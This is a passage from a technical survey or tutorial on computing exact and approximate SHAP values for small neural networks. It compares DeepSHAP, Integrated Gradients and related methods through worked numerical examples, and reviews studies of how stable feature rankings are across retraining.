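Another way to avoid evaluating all 2^n coalitions is to replace the network with a surrogate model whose structure makes Shapley values faster to compute. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) does this with TN-SHAP, which uses a tensor network as the surrogate. A tensor network stores a huge table of numbers as a set of small linked tables. In TN-SHAP, the huge table holds one coefficient for every combination of features. The surrogate multiplies together the features in each combination, multiplies the result by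 that combination's coefficient, and sums over all combinations.

The shortcut works because the Shapley formula gives the same weight to all coalitions of the same size, so we only need the total contribution for each size. TN-SHAP evaluates the surrogate with all the other features scaled by a number t, so that the contributions from coalitions of size s are multiplied by tˢ. For x1 in the worked network, the contributions total 0 for size 0, 4 for size 1 and 4 for size 2, giving the polynomial 4t + 4t². Three values of t are enough to recover its coefficients. Applying the Shapley weight for each size then gives 2, as before. In general, each feature requires 2n evaluations of the surrogate.

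We can't do this with the MLP itself, because feeding a ReLU network features at half strength doesn't add up its outputs over coalitions. The SHAP values are exact only for the surrogate. If the surrogate's output is within ε of the network's for every coalition, each SHAP value is within 2ε of the network's true value. When there are too many coalitions to check, ε has to be estimated. Heidari and colleagues report that TN-SHAP ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, a version of KernelSHAP that also measures interactions, with similar accuracy. One surrogate can serve a whole group of similar inputs, so it doesn't have to be retrained for each one.

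In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied which models allow exact SHAP values to be computed efficiently in theory. For binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1, they showed that the computation time grows only polynomially if the width of the layers stays below a fixed limit. The problem stays hard if only the number of layers is fixed. An ordinary MLP has real-valued weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

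Someone who hasn't trained a classifier yet can also choose an architecture that makes exact SHAP values easier to compute. In an additive model, each feature passes through its own small network and the logit is the sum of the outputs. Because the features don't interact, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its network's output minus the average of that output over the background. Boetius and colleagues list several less restrictive designs, including HarsanyiNet, which produces Shapley values in the same forward pass as the prediction. These designs don't help with an MLP that already exists, where the remaining way to reduce the number of runs is to use the network's own layers, as DeepSHAP and gradient-based methods do.

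## Computing SHAP values through the network's layers

Apart from VeriSHAP, the methods so far for an existing MLP use only its outputs. DeepSHAP and gradient-based methods also use its weights, which show how strongly each feature feeds into each unit. This lets them explain an output in a few passes through the network per background row, however many features there are, so a probe with 2,304 activations needs much less computation. The result is usually an approximation, and running the calculation for longer doesn't make it exact.

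The simplest calculation of this kind multiplies each feature's change from the baseline by the gradient of the logit at the input. In the worked network at (1, 1, 1), both hidden units are on, so the results are 4, 4 and 2.5. They add up to 10.5, but the logit rose by only 6.5. The sum is too high because h1 is off for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input, and the gradient at the input doesn't reflect this.

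### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) present in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replaces the gradient with a ratio of two differences. With its rescale rule, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the input, and record what goes into and comes out of every unit.
2. For each ReLU, divide the change in its output by the change in its input. This ratio is the unit's multiplier.
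3. For each connection, use the weight as the multiplier.
4. Multiply the multipliers along every path from a feature to the logit, and add up the paths.
5. Multiply the total by the feature's change from the baseline.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this is ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, with the ratio in place of each ReLU's gradient. If a unit's input has barely changed, the ratio is numerically unstable, and the ordinary gradient can replace it.

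In the worked network, the ReLUs have these multipliers:

| Unit | Input to the ReLU | Output | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | from −1 to 1 | from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| h2 | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 1 | 1 |

The path from x1 to the logit has a weight of 1 into h1, a multiplier of 1/2 and a weight of 4 out of h1, so x1 gets 1 × 1/2 × 4 = 2. x2 also gets 2, and x3 gets 1 × 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. These are the exact SHAP values. The rule works for h1 because x1 and x2 have equal weights and change by equal amounts, so any sensible rule would split the credit equally. It works for h2 because x3 is the only feature there and gets all the credit.

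### Averaging over a background

DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT to a background dataset. Lundberg and Lee's original version used the average input as its single reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows that for a nonlinear model we should run the calculation once per background row and average the results, because the marginal SHAP value is the average of the SHAP values computed with each row as the reference.

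DeepSHAP reproduces the example network's exact SHAP values of 3, 1 and 2.5 when the background rows are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If we use their average, (0, 0.5, 0), as the only baseline, the multiplier of h1 becomes 2/3 and the values become 2.67, 1.33 and 2.5.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee applied DeepSHAP to an MLP with four hidden layers of 100 units that predicts whether someone will die within fifteen years. For a 74-year-old man, age and sex got much of the credit when the background was the general population. With a background of only older men, sex got none, age got less, and physical activity got much more. They also used clustering to choose backgrounds of similar people, and tested the rankings by replacing the top-ranked features of older men with that group's average values. The prediction changed more when the ranking came from the clustered background. However, the replacement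 values came from the same group as that background, so the test favoured it.

### The error at a single ReLU

Now give the two features unequal weights:

h = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1)

The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. DeepLIFT gives x1 a value of 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and x2 a value of 0.67.

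To compute the exact SHAP values, we need the output for each coalition: 0 with neither feature, 1 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone, and 2 with both. Adding x1 raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.5. For x2, the two changes are 0 and 1, which average to 0.5.

The rescale rule in effect replaces the ReLU with a straight line through its values on the baseline and the input. The line has a slope of 2/3, so adding x2 alone raises its output by 0.67, while the real unit's output stays at 0. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* describes DeepLIFT's results as the Shapley values of a linearized version of the network. That description is accurate here, since the rule gives the line's exact Shapley values, which are wrong for the ReLU.

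An error of 0.17 can change a ranking. Suppose the logit is h + 0.6·x3, and x3 also goes from 0 to 1. The exact values for x1, x2 and x3 are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so x3 ranks second. DeepLIFT gives 1.33, 0.67 and 0.6, so x2 ranks second.

A ReLU that stays on in every coalition, or off in every coalition, is linear over the inputs that matter, so it causes no error. This is easy to check for a unit in the first hidden layer by computing the range of its possible inputs, as VeriSHAP does. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the unit never switches. The range for h is −1 to 2, which crosses zero. In an MLP with one hidden layer, the logit's errors come only from units that switch.

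### Features that cancel

The errors can be much larger when features push a unit in opposite directions. Shrikumar and colleagues use the minimum of two numbers as an example. For inputs that are zero or more, an MLP can compute it as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 0.9), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0.9. It would be 0 if either feature were set to its baseline, so each has a SHAP value of 0.45. The rescale rule instead gives x1 nothing and x2 the full 0.9. At (0.9, 1), where the output is also 0.9, it gives x1 everything and x2 nothing, so a small change in the input reverses the attributions.

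Shrikumar and colleagues' remedy, the RevealCancel rule, groups the changes that raise a unit's input separately from those that lower it. It computes Shapley values for the two groups as two players, then divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the unit's input. For the minimum, this gives each feature the correct value of 0.45. It doesn't help with ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), because both features raise the input and so fall in the same group.

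Chen, Lundberg and Lee compare the two rules by how many groups each divides a unit's inputs into. The rescale rule uses one group, and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would bring the attributions closer to the exact Shapley values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the cruder rescale rule, which can give zeros where RevealCancel doesn't, when small changes below a unit's threshold are merely noise. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at (1, 2), again with a zero baseline, the rescale rule gives both features zero because the unit is off at both the baseline and the input. RevealCancel gives the exact SHAP values, 0.5 and −0.5, because the unit switches on when only x1 is present. The zeros may make a cleaner explanation, but they aren't the network's SHAP values.

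### Errors from chaining layers

Shapley values that are exact at every layer can still combine into wrong values for the whole network. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, point out that Shapley values don't generally obey a chain rule. We can see this by explaining the worked network's probability instead of its logit. DeepLIFT's values for the logit are exact, and so is the step from logit to probability, because all of the change is attributed to the logistic function's only input. To combine the two, DeepLIFT multiplies the logit's values by the rise in probability over the rise in logit, 0.906/6.5. That gives 0.279, 0.279 and 0.349. The exact values are 0.328, 0.328 and 0.251, so DeepLIFT ranks x3 first when it should be last.

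With a single baseline, DeepLIFT's values for the probability are always proportional to its values for the logit, so they can't show when the two outputs have different feature rankings. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit because a feature's value for the probability can fall even as its contribution to the logit grows. For example, if the logit is x1 + x2 and the baseline is zero, x1's value for the probability is about 0.5 at (50, 0) but 0.25 at (100, 100), although its contribution to the logit has doubled.

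Chaining also makes the result depend on how the network is built. Consider two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1)

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g return the same output for every input, so they have the same SHAP values. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, these are 1.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT gives those values for f but 2 and −1 for g. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this weakness and suggest using DeepSHAP for debugging and finding leads to investigate, rather than for high-stakes decisions.

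### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path travelled. The method uses only the function's gradients, so f and g get the same values.

For ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), the line passes through the points (α, α), where the sum inside the ReLU is 3α − 1. The unit is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest. The gradient is therefore 2 for x1 and 1 for x2 along two-thirds of the line, which gives them attributions of about 1.33 and 0.67.

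These are DeepLIFT's numbers again, and for a reason. Along the line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average gradient is exactly its change in output divided by its change in input. For the logit of an MLP with one hidden layer, Integrated Gradients and the rescale rule always agree. Someone who runs both on such a network and finds the same ranking has confirmed only that the software works. With more hidden layers, or a sigmoid at the end, the two can differ:

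| Output, with a zero baseline | Exact SHAP values | Rescale rule | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked network's logit at (1, 1, 1) | 2, 2, 2.5 | 2, 2, 2.5 | 2, 2, 2.5 |
| ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1) | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| Minimum of x1 and x2 at (1, 0.9) | 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 |
| Worked network's probability at (1, 1, 1) | 0.328, 0.328, 0.251 | 0.279, 0.279, 0.349 | 0.329, 0.329, 0.248 |

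Integrated Gradients does well in the last row, but the row above shows that this is luck.

### A different quantity

Integrated Gradients gives 1.33 rather than the SHAP value of 1.5 because it computes a different quantity, the Aumann-Shapley value. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed this value for games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. We can approximate such a game by cutting each feature's change into a thousand small steps and adding all the steps in random order. The features then rise almost together, and nearly every order stays close to the straight line. SHAP adds each feature in a single step, so its paths run along the edges of the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

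*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) compares these paths. Every path gives the same values if the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, as in a linear model.

Owen's multilinear extension, which Sarpong and Commey mention as a link between finite games and polynomials, shows more precisely where the difference arises. Instead of setting each feature to a fraction α of its full change, it makes the feature fully present with probability α. If x1 is present with probability p and x2 with probability q, the average output of ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) is p(1 − q)·1 + pq·2, or p + pq. Its gradients are 1 + q for x1 and p for x2. Averaged along the line p = q = α, these are 1.5 and 0.5, the exact SHAP values. The two quantities differ because running a network on half-strength features isn't the same as running it with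 each feature present half of the time.

For a yes-or-no feature, half strength may also be meaningless. Integrated Gradients uses the network's behaviour at 0.5, a value that never occurs in the training data. Ancona and colleagues question how well the theory fits networks with few inputs, where a single feature can have a large effect.

Sundararajan and Najmi list proportionality among the desirable properties for comparing the two approaches. It means that credit should be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. If we treat 2·x1 and x2 as the features of our ReLU, their values are 2 and 1. Integrated Gradients divides the credit 2 to 1, as proportionality requires, and SHAP divides it 3 to 1.

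Another property, demand monotonicity, requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it shouldn't lower the feature's credit. Integrated Gradients violates it for the minimum of x1 and x2. With x2 fixed at 1, raising x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts its credit from 0.9 to 0, whereas its SHAP value rises from 0.45 to 0.5. For a feature ranking, that is a worse fault than dividing credit unevenly within a ReLU.

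### Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over a background, just as DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives it as

EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b) ]

where b is a random background row and α is a random number between 0 and 1. GradientSHAP, another name for the same method, estimates this average by sampling. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which uses it to explain why two runs of a bank's forecasting model differ, notes that with one baseline it becomes a noisy estimate of Integrated Gradients.

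In our example, each draw gives x1 a value of 2 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. After 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.09. With more draws, the estimate settles at 1.33 rather than at the SHAP value, so the name GradientSHAP is a little misleading. Some implementations also add random noise to the input, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes. According to the same paper, using the method to approximate SHAP values assumes that the features are independent and that the network is roughly linear between the baseline and the input.

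### Sending averages through the layers

Ancona and colleagues designed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), a layer-based method, to estimate the Shapley value itself. A feature's Shapley value is the unweighted average, over coalition sizes from 0 to n − 1, of its mean contribution to coalitions of that size. DASP estimates each of these mean contributions by passing a mean and a variance, instead of a single number, through the layers. It treats the input to each unit as normally distributed.

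Suppose x1 is present in the worked network and we choose one of the other two features at random. The input to h1 is 1 if we choose x2 and 0 if we choose x3, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Approximating this input with a normal distribution gives h1 an average output of 0.54, while the true average is 0.5. The approximation should improve when many features feed into each unit, because sums of many small contributions tend to be close to normal.

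The number of passes DASP needs grows polynomially with n. Ancona and colleagues report that it approximates SHAP values significantly better than existing methods on three datasets. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) tested SVEHNN, a method with similar probabilistic layers, on a network that tells the letters X and I apart from 16 points. SVEHNN used 512 evaluations per example, compared with about 65,000 for the exact values. Its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.69, against 0.54 for random sampling with the same number of evaluations. However, sampling had the lower squared error, and its rank correlation reached 0.95 with 32,000 evaluations. The network was a PointNet, an architecture for sets of points, so an MLP might give different results.

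### Measured errors

Ancona and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no exhaustive test of how accurately the fast methods approximate Shapley values in neural networks. Later measurements mostly come from papers that propose an alternative, and their networks are unusual. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, computed exact values by enumeration on three tabular datasets and compared two fast methods with them. FastSHAP, one of the two, trains a second network to predict SHAP values. The errors below are root mean squares over the features, averaged over inputs, in units of the network's output:

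| Dataset | Features | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| TV news | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 |
| Yeast | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 |

DeepSHAP was worse on all three. Its largest error was on the yeast data, where exact values require only 256 coalitions. But these networks were Harsanyi-MLPs, whose hidden units return zero if any one of their features is absent. Such strong interactions are hard for a method that relies on linear approximations, and errors may be smaller on an ordinary MLP. We also can't express these errors as percentages without knowing the size of the SHAP values.

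*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) also tested DeepSHAP on a special architecture. For an untrained network, the standard deviation of the errors was 5.23 for DeepSHAP, 0.734 for the explanations built into the architecture, and 0.0092 for KernelSHAP with about 16,000 evaluations. For most of the networks in that comparison, the reference values came from KernelSHAP with 65,536 samples, which gives KernelSHAP an advantage. These results show that DeepSHAP can be badly wrong, but we can't infer from them how wrong it typically is on a small ReLU classifier.

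### The shap library and its sum check

In the shap library, `DeepExplainer` implements DeepSHAP for PyTorch and TensorFlow models. According to its documentation, it is "meant to approximate SHAP values". The page doesn't list the supported layers, but it warns that a network must not be in training mode, because dropout (which switches off random units during training) and batch normalization behave differently in that mode. In PyTorch, we can also pass an inner layer along with the model to get values for that layer's inputs.

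According to the documentation, running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, while the error in the average output shrinks only with the square root of that number. Using more background rows doesn't reduce the error from linearizing the ReLUs.

By default, `DeepExplainer` checks that the SHAP values add up to the network's output minus its average output on the background. If the check fails, something in the network or the calculation needs attention. In one GitHub issue, developers of a tool that relies on shap turned off the check in some of their tests with `check_additivity=False` after it failed, but noted that the values might then be inaccurate.

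Passing the check is much weaker evidence. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove that if each layer's rule distributes that layer's full change, the values add up to the full change in output at every layer. The rescale rule does this by construction, whether or not it divides the change correctly. For ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), the values 1.33 and 0.67 pass, but so would 2 and 0, because both pairs add up to 2. With n features, the check is a single equation, so n − 1 of the values could be anything as long as the last one makes the total correct.

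The same kind of check is more informative for Integrated Gradients, where software replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. If we use the midpoints of five equal intervals, our ReLU is on at three of them. The values are then 1.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.8 instead of 2, so we need more points. Once the sum is right, the values are 1.33 and 0.67, but the check doesn't show how far they are from the SHAP values.

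To find that out, we need reference values for at least a few inputs. With up to about 20 features, we can compute them by enumeration, and if the network is small, there may then be little reason to use DeepSHAP. With hundreds of features, we can estimate them by permutation sampling and measure the standard error. If DeepSHAP's values differ from these estimates by several standard errors on the same background, the difference is probably due to DeepSHAP's straight-line approximation, and drawing more background rows won't remove it.

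## Ranking features and checking that the ranking is stable

To rank a network's features overall, most people use the mean absolute SHAP value. For m inputs, with φᵢⱼ as the SHAP value of feature j on input i, it is

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σ (over inputs i) |φᵢⱼ|

Without the absolute value, positive and negative contributions would cancel. This happens in the worked network when all eight combinations of 0 and 1 serve as both the background dataset and the inputs to explain. For the logit, the SHAP value of x3 is 1.25 when x3 is 1 and −1.25 when it is 0. These values average to zero, although x3 moves the logit on every input, while their mean absolute value is 1.25.

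### What the average hides

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value depends on the inputs we average over. With the baseline back at (0, 0, 0), the worked network gives these means:

| Inputs explained | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations of 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| x1 and x2 always 1, x3 equal to 1 half the time | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |

x1 and x2 get credit only when both are 1, which happens in two of the eight combinations. So x3 ranks first over all eight inputs and last when x1 and x2 are always 1, with the same network and the same baseline. A spam filter's ranking can change from one year's email to the next even if nobody touches the filter.

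The average also doesn't show how a feature's SHAP values vary across inputs. A feature with a value of 10 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest has the same mean as a feature with a value of 1 on every input. If it's important to find features that strongly affect only a few predictions, it helps to plot all the values or report a high percentile next to the mean.

Sampling error inflates a feature's mean absolute SHAP value, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel once we take absolute values. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is 0 on every input, and our estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.1. The feature's mean absolute value will then be about 0.08, however many inputs we explain. When the estimates are rough, the order of the lowest-ranked features is therefore partly due to sampling error.

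### Adding direction: the φ-Table

A high rank doesn't show whether larger values of a feature raise or lower the output, and sometimes they do neither consistently. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model containing the square of a feature to prove that a feature can be important without having an overall direction. The same can happen in an MLP that computes an absolute value, as |x1| = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1). Suppose the logit is 3·|x1| + x2, where x1 is −2, −1, 1 or 2 and x2 is −1 or 1, all equally likely and independent. With the same data as background, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.5 for x1 and 1 for x2, but the best linear fit to the logit has a slope of 0 for x1 and 1 for x2.

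The φ-Table adds regression results to a SHAP ranking. To build it, we fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output, rather than the true outcome, from the top-ranked features, with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each row shows a feature's SHAP importance and rank next to its regression coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value. Two further measures indicate how far to trust the coefficients. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces. Bootstrap stability measures how little the coefficients change when we refit the regression on resampled inputs.

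In one random forest that predicts Californian house prices, average occupancy ranks second by SHAP importance (0.194), ahead of latitude (0.141). Occupancy has a coefficient of −0.028, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.066, and a stability of 0.149 out of a maximum of 1. Latitude has a coefficient of −0.609 and a stability of 0.980. So occupancy affects the forest's predictions, but we can't summarize its effect as "more occupants, lower price" or the reverse.

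Kim and colleagues tested only regression models and left classification as an extension, for which the logit would be a natural output. They also didn't correct their p-values for using the SHAP ranking to select the features. I think a bigger gap is that, for the φ-Table, they resample only the explained inputs and keep the model fixed. High stability in the table is therefore not evidence that a retrained network would produce a similar one.

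### Three sources of change

If we run the whole analysis twice and get two rankings, the difference can come from three places:

- Coalition sampling, unless we enumerate every coalition.
- The background sample, unless we use the whole training set.
- Retraining, because a new random seed gives a different network. Exact SHAP values for two networks can disagree without either being wrong.

Rerunning only the explainer does not show how retraining affects the ranking. This doesn't matter if we want to describe one network that is already in use, because its own exact ranking is the right one. But if we want to say which features an MLP trained on this data relies on, the ranking should stay stable when we retrain with a different seed.

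Retraining is most troublesome for collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that the data hardly distinguish them. Suppose x1 = x2 in every row, and two training runs end with these functions:

f = 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2

g = 0.4·x1 + 0.6·x2

The networks f and g make identical predictions on the data. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the SHAP values are 0.6 and 0.4 for f but 0.4 and 0.6 for g, so they rank the features in opposite orders.

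The random starting weights are enough to cause this. As in the coin example, gradient descent on a linear model leaves the difference between the two weights at its starting value, so x1 ranks first for half of all seeds. More rows of the same kind don't help, because they contain no information about this difference. Weight decay shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it, so the two features approach a tie, but their order in a sorted list still depends on the seed. Conditional SHAP values would give both features equal credit in both networks.

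### Repeated runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues measured how much the feature rankings for individual inputs change between runs. They used two small datasets, German Credit (988 applicants, 16 features) and Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), and two large ones, ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). On each dataset they trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 64 to 128 units, and the FT-Transformer, a transformer adapted to tables. They computed SHAP values for the predicted probability, using 100 background rows in the main experiments.

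To measure the effect of retraining, they trained each model with five seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed. To measure the effect of the explainer, they kept one trained model and drew five background sets. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each test input. KernelSHAP's budget of up to 1,024 coalitions is enough to evaluate every coalition on all the datasets except German Credit, so on the other three, nearly all of the explainer's variation should come from the choice of background set.

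On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than the explainer did, although some models were exceptions. The explainer had the larger effect on the two large datasets. This pattern is plausible because a small dataset constrains a network less.

How unstable the explanations looked depended heavily on the measure. Hwang and colleagues compared the distance between two lists of SHAP values with the distance they would expect if the credit varied randomly. In the main experiments, the share of comparisons above that reference distance rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Yet the set of top three features often changed, because a small shift in SHAP values can swap the ranks of two features with similar values.

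For MLPs, the paper's clearest figures come from two additional experiments, both with a single trained network and five runs of the explainer:

| Dataset | Features | Two runs disagree on the top feature | At least one of five runs disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 9.0% of pairs | 16.5% of inputs |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 37.9% of pairs | 54.8% of inputs |

On the Diabetes dataset, two runs agreed on the top three features in 80.1% of comparisons. The arrhythmia dataset, from 420 patients, was much harder. KernelSHAP could sample only 1,024 of the 2²⁷⁸ coalitions, and a setting limited each explanation to ten features.

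Using the full training set as the background removed nearly all the disagreement on Diabetes. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons for the MLP and the FT-Transformer. The background no longer varied, so the likely cause is coalition sampling, which used 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions.

The larger figures in the same study are for the FT-Transformer, not MLPs. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with 100 background rows, two explanations of the same transformer had different top-three feature sets in 49% of comparisons and different top features in 42.9%. With 1,600 background rows, the top-three sets differed in 19% of comparisons.

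Explanations were usually less stable for inputs with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 than for inputs below 0.1 or above 0.9, but on Give Me Some Credit the confident predictions had the less stable rankings for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small SHAP values leave small gaps between neighbouring features in the ranking, so a little noise can reorder them. In their most extreme example, the FT-Transformer gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, although the typical German Credit applicant had a consistent top three.

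The rankings from k-means backgrounds were repeatable, but they were based on a different value function from the one the full background defines. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with k-means backgrounds and 6% with random rows. Decision trees give the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks returned slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs. The freight study below also used a k-means background, so its explanations may be repeatable without matching those from a full background.

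### The Attribution Impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the problem with f and g into a theorem. They consider a ranking of features and define three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j more credit than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, so there are no ties.

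The theorem assumes that one model gives j more credit than k and another gives k more credit than j. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say j. If it is stable, it puts j first for both models. But the second model gives k more credit, so a faithful ranking would have to put k first. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

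The proof is short because its assumption, called the Rashomon property, already contains most of the conclusion. To see when an MLP has this property, suppose we swap its first-layer weights for features j and k. If j and k play symmetric roles in the data, the swapped network has the same expected loss as the original but ranks the two features in the opposite order. The usual random initialization draws the weights for all inputs from the same distribution, so training should produce both orders equally often. The theorem therefore applies to MLPs and to any other type of model with this property.

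It doesn't show how far apart the two features' credit will be. For that, Caraker and colleagues derive separate results for each type of model:

| Type of model | Credit of the favoured feature relative to the other |
|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation |
| Lasso | Infinite, because it drops one of the features |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as the number of trees grows |
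| Neural network | No general formula |

The formula for boosted trees is idealized. At a correlation of 0.9, it gives 5.3 times as many splits on the favoured feature as on each of the others, but in the paper's simulations XGBoost's trees split on it only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on tree depth.

Correlated features can have a stable order if one matters clearly more, so the impossibility "under collinearity" in the paper's subtitle is broader than what the paper proves. In a dataset of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. But age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

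What matters is the gap between two features compared with the variation between training runs. Write Δ for the average difference in their importance and σ for its standard deviation across retrained models. If the difference is roughly normal, the share of models that reverse the average order is

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when Δ is 0, 16% when Δ equals σ, and 2.3% when Δ is twice σ.

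### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

The survey describes 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will miss many pairs whose true flip rate is only just above 10%. But the figure could also be too high. By the survey's own calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A dataset with 20 such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The high rate among datasets with many features may therefore partly reflect their larger number of pairs. All the models were XGBoost, so the survey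 gives no rate for MLPs.

The survey computed SHAP values on a fixed set of inputs for each dataset, which is good practice. Many of the paper's other experiments split the data into training and test sets differently for each seed, so the explained inputs changed along with the model. On the Breast Cancer data, which has 30 features, 37% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable for XGBoost under these changing splits, compared with 23% when the test set was fixed. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test sets, but they also fixed the training rows, which may explain part of it.

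They also trained 20 MLPs on the Breast Cancer data, and compared them with 20 explanations of a single MLP:

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| The trained MLP | 380 of 435 (87%) |
| The background, 50 rows | 47 of 435 (11%) |
| The background, 200 rows | 18 of 435 (4%) |

If these MLPs also had different data splits, the 87% probably overstates the effect of retraining alone. Still, the gap between 87% and 11% is large, and it agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding that retraining matters more on small datasets. The worst perimeter and the worst area of the cell nuclei, two nearly identical measurements, swapped places in 40% of the MLPs but never when only the background changed.

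### Other evidence from neural networks

In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect influenza infection from proteins, lipids and metabolites in human lung cells. Each type of molecule had its own small fully connected network, and a further layer combined them. The researchers trained ten networks for each setting on the same data, so the ten differed only in their starting weights and in dropout. They used `DeepExplainer` to compute SHAP values and ranked the molecules by mean absolute SHAP value.

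Some molecules near the top in one run fell below the median in another. Others ranked low in most runs but occasionally reached the top, so they could easily have looked important in a single run. Claborne and colleagues also added up to 4,000 columns of random noise, which made the rankings of the real molecules drift from the original. Resizing the layers to compensate reduced the drift with one starting size but increased it with another.

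This was a hard test because one dataset had 60 samples and more than 5,000 molecules. `DeepExplainer`'s approximation error may also differ between networks, which would add to the instability. A random forest trained on only the top 10% of molecules did about as well as the original networks on the harder of the two classification tasks. One possible explanation is that many molecules carry the same information, so different networks could rely on different but equally useful ones.

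In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained small MLPs and other models to predict whether medical shipments travel by air or by surface, using 47 features. They repeated the analysis 20 times and compared the top-five lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity averaged 0.38 for their baseline MLP, 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest. Two lists that share three of their five features have a similarity of 0.43, so the MLP's lists typically shared two or three.

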